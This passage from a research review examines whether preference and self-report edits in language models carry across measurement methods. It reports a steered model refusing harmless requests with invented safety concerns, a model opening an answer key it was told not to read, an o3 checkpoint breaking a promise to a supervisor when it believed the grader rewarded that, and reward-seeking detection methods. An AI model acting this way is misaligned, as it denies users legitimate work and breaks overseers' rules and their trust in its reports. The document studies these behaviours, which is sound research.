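The researchers estimated the trained models' weights from their choices between new options. These estimates correlated .84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a decision and to state how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The stated weights correlated .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini with the weights estimated from their choices. For the original models, these correlations were .10 and −.01.

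This is one of the clearest cases of a shift in choices carrying over to numerical reports. The design also provides discriminant validity, because the 500 weights were random and half of them were likely negative, so neither greater decisiveness nor higher numbers in general could reproduce the pattern. A correlation of .54 still leaves about 70% of the variance in the stated weights unexplained, though some of that is no doubt random error.

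However, the preferences belonged to characters, and both the training and the test named the character. GPT-4o had learned how Macbeth chooses a flat and could describe how he does it. It is unknown whether GPT-4o would choose the same flat for itself, or describe such a flat if asked an open question.

In a second round, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports of the weights for half of the characters. Accuracy for the other half rose to .74 and .75. It also rose for preferences the models had never been trained on, from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. These gains are useful for anyone who wants models to explain themselves, but they don't test the original edit, because the models had now been trained to report weights. The relevant figures for that test are the .54 and .50 from before this round.

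A later study, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), suggests that such training has limits. Four families of models became better at predicting their own answer to a particular prompt, but their knowledge of how they tend to behave across situations did not improve.

### Steering with descriptions and with choices

The experiments so far differ in too many ways to show why some changes spread and others don't. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, removed many of these differences by studying a single trait in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and using activation steering throughout. They varied the source of the steering vector.

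To build a vector, they usually subtracted the model's average activations for risk-averse material from those for risk-seeking material. The risk-seeking material might describe an adventurous person, list the personality traits of a risk-taker, or tell the model to take risks in a certain game. They built the remaining vectors only from situations in which the model itself had played more or less boldly. They tested each vector on two gambling tasks and two questionnaires. The table gives the median effects in units of the standard deviation of random vectors' effects, and anything below 3.5 counts as no clear effect.

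| Source of the vector | Risk-taking in the tasks | Self-reported risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 on the two questionnaires |

Vectors from descriptions changed what the models said about themselves, but had no clear effect on their gambling in any of 40 combinations of vector, model and task. Vectors from choices changed the models' gambling but not what they said about themselves. Increasing the vectors' strength up to eightfold didn't change this pattern.

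Only the task instructions affected both. But one of these instructions told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so the vector might do little more than push the model towards large quantities. When the researchers removed the directions associated with quantities, answer formats and similar cues, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour.

The 42.1 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers built those vectors from choices in the same task they used for the test. On the other gambling task, the vectors kept only 7% of their effect, or roughly 3 on the table's scale, which is no longer a clear effect. This shows that a change in behaviour can be limited to one format, just as a change in questionnaire answers can, even though both tasks (turning over cards and pumping up a balloon that may burst) are standard measures of risk-taking.

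Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that moved behaviour with a second that moved self-reports. By changing the sign of the second vector, they could make the two measures change together or in opposite directions. When they tried to make them change in opposite directions, the model claimed to take more risks while taking fewer, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

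This seems to conflict with Betley and colleagues' result, in which training on risky choices did change self-descriptions. The models differ, and fine-tuning can alter much more of a network than a single averaged vector does. But the use of steering can't fully explain the conflict, because according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, other researchers taught a model to take risks by training only a steering vector, and it could still describe the tendency. A vector optimised to produce risky choices may capture something that an average over past choices misses. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of vector on the same models and tests.

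### A vector fitted to pairwise choices

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* also begins with a model's own choices, but across thousands of tasks. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks at a time, fitted a utility to each task, and looked for a direction in the activations that predicted these utilities. On tasks left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the utilities at about .87.

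They then steered with that direction on 150 pairs, pushing one task in each pair up and the other down. With no persona in the prompt, the model's chance of choosing the first task went from about .01 at one extreme to about .99 at the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect. When they steered only one of the two tasks, pushing it down worked much better than pushing it up, perhaps because the model already rated most ordinary tasks highly.

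Those results show very strong control over pairwise choices, the format in which the researchers had found the direction. In open-ended text there is no second task to choose, so they could only steer the model towards or away from its current task. Without steering, the model cooperated. At the negative extreme, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify refusing. At the positive extreme, it talked about its own preferences and refused work it considered beneath it. When asked to rate its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10, it answered 0 at one extreme and 12 at the other.

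The ratings moved the same way as the choices, but the text seems inconsistent with them, since the model was uncooperative at both extremes. Gilg and colleagues interpret the steering direction as a positive or negative stance whose content depends on the situation. That fits their examples, though they show only a few. An answer of 12 out of 10 suggests the steering was too strong for the model to use the scale properly.

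The open-ended examples show that the vector affects more than one-letter answers, but not that a preference for one task over another carries over to free text. They don't include the most relevant test for a preference edit, which is to steer towards a particular task, such as writing metaphors, and check whether the model brings it up when nobody has offered it. The steering result may not hold for all models either. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar direction predicted choices even better (.94), but steering with it had no comparable effect.

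### Training on self-reports of welfare

The most direct test of whether changing a model's self-reports changes its behaviour would be to train it only on reports about itself and then observe what it does. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to give positive reports about its own welfare and, as an inverse control, distressed ones. They give no behavioural results for this intervention, so it is still unknown whether the training changed anything except the reports.

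They do report behaviour for other kinds of fine-tuning. They define functional welfare as dispositions that resemble signs of high or low welfare and vary with how well the model represents itself as doing at its goals. To lower it, they repeatedly rejected the model's answers. After seven rejections, the model broke rules or otherwise misbehaved in 65% of opportunities, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from the model opening an answer key it had been told not to read.

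Next they fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to maths problems, written in a calm or neutral tone. Both versions reduced the frustration that the model expressed when its answers were rejected, with little difference between them. The reduction may have been a change in style. It may also have reinforced itself, because a model that writes calmly then has its own calm replies in its context.

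Jhaveri and colleagues had the original and fine-tuned models continue the same conversation, in which the original model had already faced seven rejections. Every fine-tuned model misbehaved less than the original, by 12 to 39 percentage points. Because the text was identical, the difference must have come from the weights.

That check also works well for preferences. In any test that takes several turns, an edited model's early answers become part of the prompt for its later ones. Suppose an edit makes a model say that it enjoys converting temperatures. It may later choose that task only because that is consistent with its earlier answer. Giving the edited model and the control checkpoint the same history rules out this explanation for a difference between their choices.

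The experiment also shows why a comparison with the original model is not enough. Most of the fine-tuned models misbehaved less after neutral conversations too, so the training had improved their behaviour in general and had hardly changed how they responded to rejection. The extra misbehaviour caused by rejection fell in only two models, one trained to have a joyful character and one trained on invented documents that presented failure as normal. Both became worse at correcting errors. Neutral narration, the control for the calm tone, reduced misbehaviour by 16.3 percentage points, against 18.5 for calm narration with the same error-finding exercises, so the tone itself probably mattered little. The researchers also made a matched control for the invented documents, but did not include it in their comparison on identical conversations.

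Other parts of the study apply less well to preferences. Judged frustration fell to almost nothing after one neutral turn, whereas a preference is meant to be stable. We also can't infer which outcomes the model favours from its reading an answer key after repeated failure.

### The cells that remain empty

Put side by side, these experiments cover different parts of the matrix. "Trained" marks the format that the researchers used to make the edit.

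| Experiment | Choice between options | Rating or self-report | Ranking | Free text | Judgement or behaviour in a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Missing | Trained, shifted | Missing | Missing | Judgements shifted for most values, games mixed |
| Han and colleagues | Missing | Shifted | Missing | Missing | Little or no shift |
| Wu and colleagues | Shifted | Missing | Missing | Trained | Shifted |
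| Plunkett and colleagues | Trained, shifted | Shifted | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, vectors from choices | Missing | Barely shifted | Missing | Missing | Trained, shifted, but little effect on the other task |
| Gilg and colleagues | Trained, shifted | Shifted in a few examples | Missing | Changed, but not tested for a particular task | Missing |

The empty ranking column matters least, since ranking has so much in common with pairwise choice. Free text about the target preference would be more useful, as would a task in which the edited model has to give something up. Both can be tested on existing checkpoints without more training. A researcher could ask each of the 30 checkpoints that Nie and colleagues made what it would do with a free afternoon, and then offer it a choice between an ambitious job and a dull one that is worth more points.

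## What agreement across methods does and does not prove

Suppose a researcher fills in the missing cells for one edit. After training on A-or-B questions, a model favours converting temperatures over writing metaphors. Its ratings, free text and costly choices all shift the same way relative to the control checkpoint, and its untouched preferences stay where they were. The researcher concludes that the preference changed. Written out, the argument has three premises:

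1. The target preference shifts in several methods, and the untouched preferences do not.
2. The methods share few sources of error.
3. No other single cause would produce the same pattern.

Agreement across methods makes a real change in preference probable but not certain. Suppose the result on each of three held-out methods has an 80% chance of shifting if the preference changed, and a 20% chance if the edit only taught a habit. If the errors are independent, all three results shift with probability $.8^3=.512$ after a real change and $.2^3=.008$ after a habit, so seeing three shifts multiplies the odds of a real change by 64. If a habit instead shifts either all three results or none, the probability of three shifts after a habit rises to .2, and seeing them multiplies the odds by only about 2.6.

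If some other cause would shift each method's results 80% of the time, just as a real change in preferences would, the likelihood ratio is 1, and agreement across methods doesn't favor either explanation. Adding more methods like these doesn't help. The researcher needs an observation that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

### Which preference shifted?

Whether each method shows a shift is mostly a matter of measurement, but researchers can easily define agreement too strictly. If each of three methods independently has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, all three will detect it only 51% of the time. A researcher who required three significant results would therefore reject about half of all successful edits. It makes more sense to report each shift with its confidence interval and compare it with the shift expected from the method's sensitivity.

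Methods can also agree about a preference that the researcher has mislabelled, and no choice of methods can fix this. Converting ten temperatures takes fewer words than writing ten metaphors, so an edit that made the model favour short answers would shift its ratings, free text and choices that involve a sacrifice towards temperatures. Wang and colleagues avoided this confusion by comparing tedious and creative tasks that required the same amount of output. Here the researcher could offer a single metaphor against a table of 200 temperatures. If the edited model picks the metaphor, the edit probably changed its disposition towards length rather than towards temperatures. Measuring preferences that the edit was not meant to change gives some protection, but only against the alternatives that the researcher thought to include.

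Researchers also can't fully establish that the methods don't share errors. Planted habits test only for errors that somebody thought of, and even otherwise unrelated methods share the model, the language and the fine-tuning run. Researchers can make a shared error unlikely, but they still have to consider specific causes that could affect every method at once.

### A consistent self-description

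The edit may have trained the model to describe itself as liking orderly work. It would then rate conversions highly, mention them in free text and pick them in pairwise choices because all three responses fit that description.

Models' self-descriptions can be very consistent. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models two scales. One covers distress, loss of control and other states that assistants usually disclaim, and the other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Every item came in three forms: an original questionnaire item, a paraphrase, and a new statement about the same facet. Scores on the same scale correlated .84 between forms, while scores on different scales correlated .27.

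By Campbell and Fiske's standards this is a good result, but Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the scores as response policies that training has shaped. The quarter of models with the lowest distress scores endorsed distress items at .19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering as themselves, and at .47 when answering as a typical person. For the quarter with the highest scores, the two figures were nearly the same (.54 and .58). The study doesn't establish whether the reluctance to claim distress affects anything except self-reports.

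Having the model choose between two jobs by starting one can help show whether an edit changed its preference or only its self-description, because the model doesn't have to describe itself. If its ratings and free-text answers have shifted but this choice hasn't, and the task is known to be sensitive enough to detect a changed preference, the edit probably changed only the self-description.

If the model's choice of work has shifted too, the explanation is harder to rule out, because training on self-descriptions can change behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* reports that fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour. On one test, the models' self-reports became more accurate, but so did predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models. The fine-tuned models had become more typical, so part of the gain in accuracy did not come from self-knowledge.

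A model's words and actions can come to agree because both have moved towards the same self-description. If that self-description guided everything the model did, no known observation would cleanly distinguish it from a preference. A researcher could retrain the self-description and see whether the model's choices changed too, but the new training might change the choices directly.

A further, weaker check is to ask the model what other people would prefer. Wu and colleagues trained some models on reactions presented as their own and others on the same reactions attributed to someone named Sam. Both kinds of training changed the models' judgements about themselves, about Sam and about Jordan, who never appeared in training, by similar amounts. If an edited model now predicts that everyone would rather convert temperatures, it may have learned a general assumption about how such questions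 are answered. But a model with a real preference might also attribute it to others, so this result wouldn't be decisive.

### A persona

Alternatively, the edit may have taught the model to play a character, such as a meticulous clerk. A model playing this character well would say in free text that it enjoys conversions, and would give up points to do them. Han and colleagues found that personas hardly affected two behavioural tasks, but Wu and colleagues found that describing a belief in the prompt reproduced the behavioural effects of training in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. A shift in behaviour therefore does not rule out a persona.

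Changing the role is a better test. Wu and colleagues trained their models with a system prompt that cast them as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. They then repeated the questionnaire with no system prompt, and again with a prompt that described a helpful assistant. The shift fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size, which suggests that it depended partly, but not entirely, on the role used in training.

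The researcher can also test preferences the character would be expected to have. A meticulous clerk, for example, would probably rather check a spreadsheet than plan a party. If the model also shifts toward that preference, a persona becomes a more plausible explanation, though an overly broad edit could have the same effect.

A change in the model's preferences is hardest to distinguish from a change in the preferences of the character it plays by default, the helpful assistant. Developers train the assistant too, and no known observation separates the two changes. Examining the model's activations may not help. Williams describes a study in which Anthropic researchers found directions for 171 emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model used the same directions for its own side of the conversation, for users and for characters in stories. A direction for preferences might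 likewise be the same regardless of whose preference it represents. This may matter little to a developer, since most users interact with the default assistant. It matters more if users can easily switch the assistant into another role.

### Giving graders the answer they want

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model could learn to predict which outputs will score highly and produce them. If it recognised the ratings, the free-text question and the choice of jobs as a test, it could give the expected answer in all three. Requiring the model to give up points for its choice wouldn't solve this, because a model that predicted approval for giving up points would give them up.

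In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect this behaviour, which they call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking normally looks the same as doing what the developer intended, because the grader usually rewards that. To tell the two apart, they changed what the model believed about its grader.

They fine-tuned one copy of a model on about 9,000 invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader wanted one thing and users or the developer's leadership wanted the opposite. A second copy learned from documents with the wishes reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never how models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. If $R$ is how often a copy does some particular thing, the measure of reward-seeking is

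$$\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants it})-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants the opposite}),$$

where the logit is the log odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

Tests need to make the grader and another authority want different things. When Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about only one authority at a time, the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader could therefore have been trying to please its users.

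They applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke its promise when the grader's wishes, as described in the documents, conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership.

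| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint could look honest or dishonest depending on what it believed the grader wanted. The difference between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises much less often than it originally did. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient.

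To apply this to an edit, the researcher would train two copies of the edited model, each on a different set of documents. In the first set, graders would reward choosing temperatures and developers would want metaphors, and in the second set these would be reversed. Both copies should keep choosing temperatures if the edited model had come to prefer them, but the second copy should switch to metaphors if the model was giving graders the expected answer.

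The control checkpoint needs the same tests, because the method is better at detecting differences between models than at measuring one model in absolute terms. Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the authority each version was trained to please, but on three of the four sets of tasks the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to that version's training, which is plausible because the original model already tended to favour the grader. The trained version did favour users more than the original did, as intended.

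A negative result would still be hard to interpret. The model may not be reward-seeking, or it may have learned the documents' claims and failed to recall them during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe repeatedly to get reliable results, and they warn that more capable models might notice that someone had altered their beliefs. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt is simpler but has the same weakness. In one of their examples, a model identified the stated wish as a trap and did the opposite.

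### An edit trained on every method

A developer who knows about the five methods could train the model on all of them. Results from the five methods would then agree whether the edited model's preference had changed or it had learned five separate habits. In the calculation above, agreement would multiply the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged.

To tell whether training changed a preference or produced five separate habits, researchers can test the model with a new method, preferably one that somebody else designs after the training has finished. For example, they might ask the model to plan a team's week and assign itself one of the jobs. There is reason to expect a shift in that task if the preference changed, but little reason to expect one if the model only learned five separate habits.

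Training on many formats may still be the best way to change a preference, but it does not reduce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can score equally well by correctly anticipating what its grader will reward or by doing what the developer intended, so training does not favour one over the other.

### When the methods disagree

If the held-out methods show no shift, that does not prove the change is bound to one format. The inference assumes that a real change in preference would have shifted the held-out methods too, and a real change can fail to do so in several ways.

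The simplest case is an insensitive method. Suppose the preference has changed by 0.8 standard deviations, but a method registers only 30% of any change and has a standard error of 0.14. The expected measured shift is 0.24, and a two-sided test at the 5% level will miss the change about 60% of the time.

Ceiling effects hide changes in preferences that were already strong. A rise from 95% to 99% is as large in log odds as a rise from 50% to 84%, though it looks much smaller in percentage points. Using log odds, as Højmark and colleagues do, makes these changes comparable but can't recover information lost at the ceiling. With 40 answers, a rise from 95% to 99% moves the expected number of choices for temperatures from 38 to 39.6, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The researcher needs a harder comparison, such as one with a more attractive alternative or one where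 the model must give up more for its preferred option.

Refusals can hide a shift in preferences as well as exaggerate one. Suppose the control checkpoint splits its choices evenly, while the edited model would choose temperatures in 32 of 40 trials but refuses in 24 of those 32. Its remaining answers split eight to eight, so the measured shift is zero. Neutral answers, which were very common in *Mind the Gap*, can also hide a shift.

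The preference itself may depend on context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The models could reason before choosing. The researchers fitted utilities separately for each context and treated the ratio of two outcomes' utilities as an exchange rate. Averaged over the models, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes.

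The overall order of outcomes was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of .96 between contexts. Even so, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

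The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts. A typical pair of contexts differed by a factor of 1.55. The ratios also depend on the zero point, which Trhlik and colleagues fixed at "no change". If two outcomes have utilities of 2.0 and 1.0, their exchange rate is 2. If only "no change" becomes more attractive, by 0.5, the utilities become 1.5 and 0.5 and the rate rises to 3, even though the gap between the two outcomes stays the same. Some of the variation across contexts could therefore come from changes in the value of "no change" alone.

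Context still seems to matter more than wording. In a related experiment on preferences between countries, changing the context significantly affected Llama 3.3 70B in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected.

Context can easily pass for method in a test of an edit, since ratings usually come from a plain questionnaire and costly choices from a work task. The two can be separated by using every method in every context, as in these hypothetical shifts:

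| Edit | Context | Rating | Free text | Costly choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent change | News article | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Context-dependent change | Reddit post | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Format-bound change | News article | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Format-bound change | Reddit post | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A researcher who collected ratings only for news articles and free text only for Reddit posts would get 0.7 and 0.0 for both edits. The full table shows that the context-dependent edit changed a preference the model expresses when writing news, whether the researcher measures it with ratings or free text.

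### Is there a preference behind the answers?

The argument so far assumes that a preference exists for the methods to measure. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form their preferences while answering. A pan balance and a sliding scale rank two objects by weight in the same order because the objects had weights before anyone measured them. But people may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. On Slovic's account, they do this because choosing and pricing bring different considerations to mind, and they have no complete list of preferences to consult.

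The case for models is at least as strong. In a new conversation, a model without a memory feature has no record of its earlier answers. It computes each answer from its weights and the prompt, and no one has shown that the weights contain a ranking of tasks it could look up. There may also be no neutral way to ask. Trhlik and colleagues found that models reasoned in a formal, heavily hedged style when the prompt contained no writing task, so the plain question was itself a particular context.

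A constructivist can also explain agreement. On this view, two methods agree when they lead the model to draw on the same considerations as it builds its answers. An edit that made orderliness more salient could therefore jointly shift ratings, free text and choices that require a sacrifice. If the constructivist is right, the third premise is false even when the researcher has ruled out personas, self-descriptions and reward-seeking, because agreement always has a cause other than a single preference behind the methods.

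Slovic claims only that people often construct preferences, and he has in mind important, complex or unfamiliar options such as jobs and surgical treatments. People can also learn to be consistent. Preference reversals disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A constructivist could say that those markets built a preference, much as a model edit trained on the whole test battery might.

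According to the dispositional reply, a model can have preferences even though it computes every answer afresh. A calculator works out 7 × 8 each time, yet it has a stable disposition to display 56. Wang and colleagues define preferences as stable dispositions to choose, which require no stored ranking. Some philosophers apply the same idea to desires in general. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper with the same title as the Center for AI Safety's study, explains that a dispositionalist looks at all of a system's behavioural dispositions. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes a related view, interpretationism, which holds roughly that a system has desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational.

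On these views, a pattern across methods is part of what it means to have a preference, so the researcher doesn't need to find something further behind it. This removes some rival explanations, because a self-description that guides everything the model does is a preference, and so is a persona that the model never drops. Reward-seeking remains a rival, because dispositions include what the model would do if it believed that graders wanted something else. The researcher also still has to infer the whole pattern from five methods.

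Dispositionalists have trouble deciding how much of the pattern is enough to count as a preference, since even a habit of answering with certain letters is a disposition. An edit should probably be judged across the range of situations in which people will use the model, but that range depends on the developer's purposes as well as on the model.

The mixture of orderings that Chawla and colleagues propose falls between the two views. They say only that a model behaves as if it had these orderings, and make no claim about its mechanism. In the runaway-car dilemmas, one ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's took nearly five. An edit might change how often a model uses each ordering without altering any of them. Average shifts could then agree across methods even though the model still favoured metaphors in a minority of conversations as strongly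 as before. To detect this, a researcher would have to look at the spread of repeated answers as well as their average.

### Reading a partly convergent matrix

Suppose the edit towards temperatures shifts ratings by 0.7, free text by 0.6 and the choice of work by 0.0. Earlier tests showed that all three methods can detect a planted preference. The preferences the edit didn't target haven't changed.

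A constructivist would conclude that the edit changed how the model constructs answers to questions about what it likes, and that the model bases its choice of work on something else. On this view, it would be a mistake to ask which result shows the real preference. The researcher should report each result with the procedure that produced it, and predict the model's behaviour in deployment from the procedure most like deployment.

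A dispositionalist would say that the model now has a narrow preference, which appears when it talks about tasks but not when it picks one. Whether that counts as preferring temperatures depends on how broad a pattern of behavior a preference has to be. If the developer wanted to change which tasks the model does, the edit failed on either account.

Wu and colleagues' results are a real example, although they concern models' beliefs about themselves rather than preferences. Forced choices largely distinguished the six trained beliefs, while established rating scales shifted only in a generally positive or negative direction. Training on "incapable" and "worthless" had the predicted effects on behaviour, but "unlovable" had no clear effect of its own. A dispositionalist could credit the models with a fairly broad belief that they are incapable and a much narrower one that they are unlovable.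 A constructivist would point out that the rating scales did not show this difference, so what the models seemed to believe depended on how the researchers asked.

The two accounts lead to different predictions for the next method. If the edited model has a narrow verbal preference for temperatures, the researcher can estimate its size from the existing results. With sensitivities of 0.7 for ratings and 0.6 for free text, both shifts imply a change of 1.0 in the preference. A new verbal method with a sensitivity of 0.8 should then show a shift of about 0.8, and a new choice between jobs should show hardly any. A constructivist would expect such forecasts to work only when the new question raises similar considerations. The researcher would have good reason to speak of one preference if the forecasts kept succeeding with very different questions, but a list of results by method would describe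 the model better if they kept failing.
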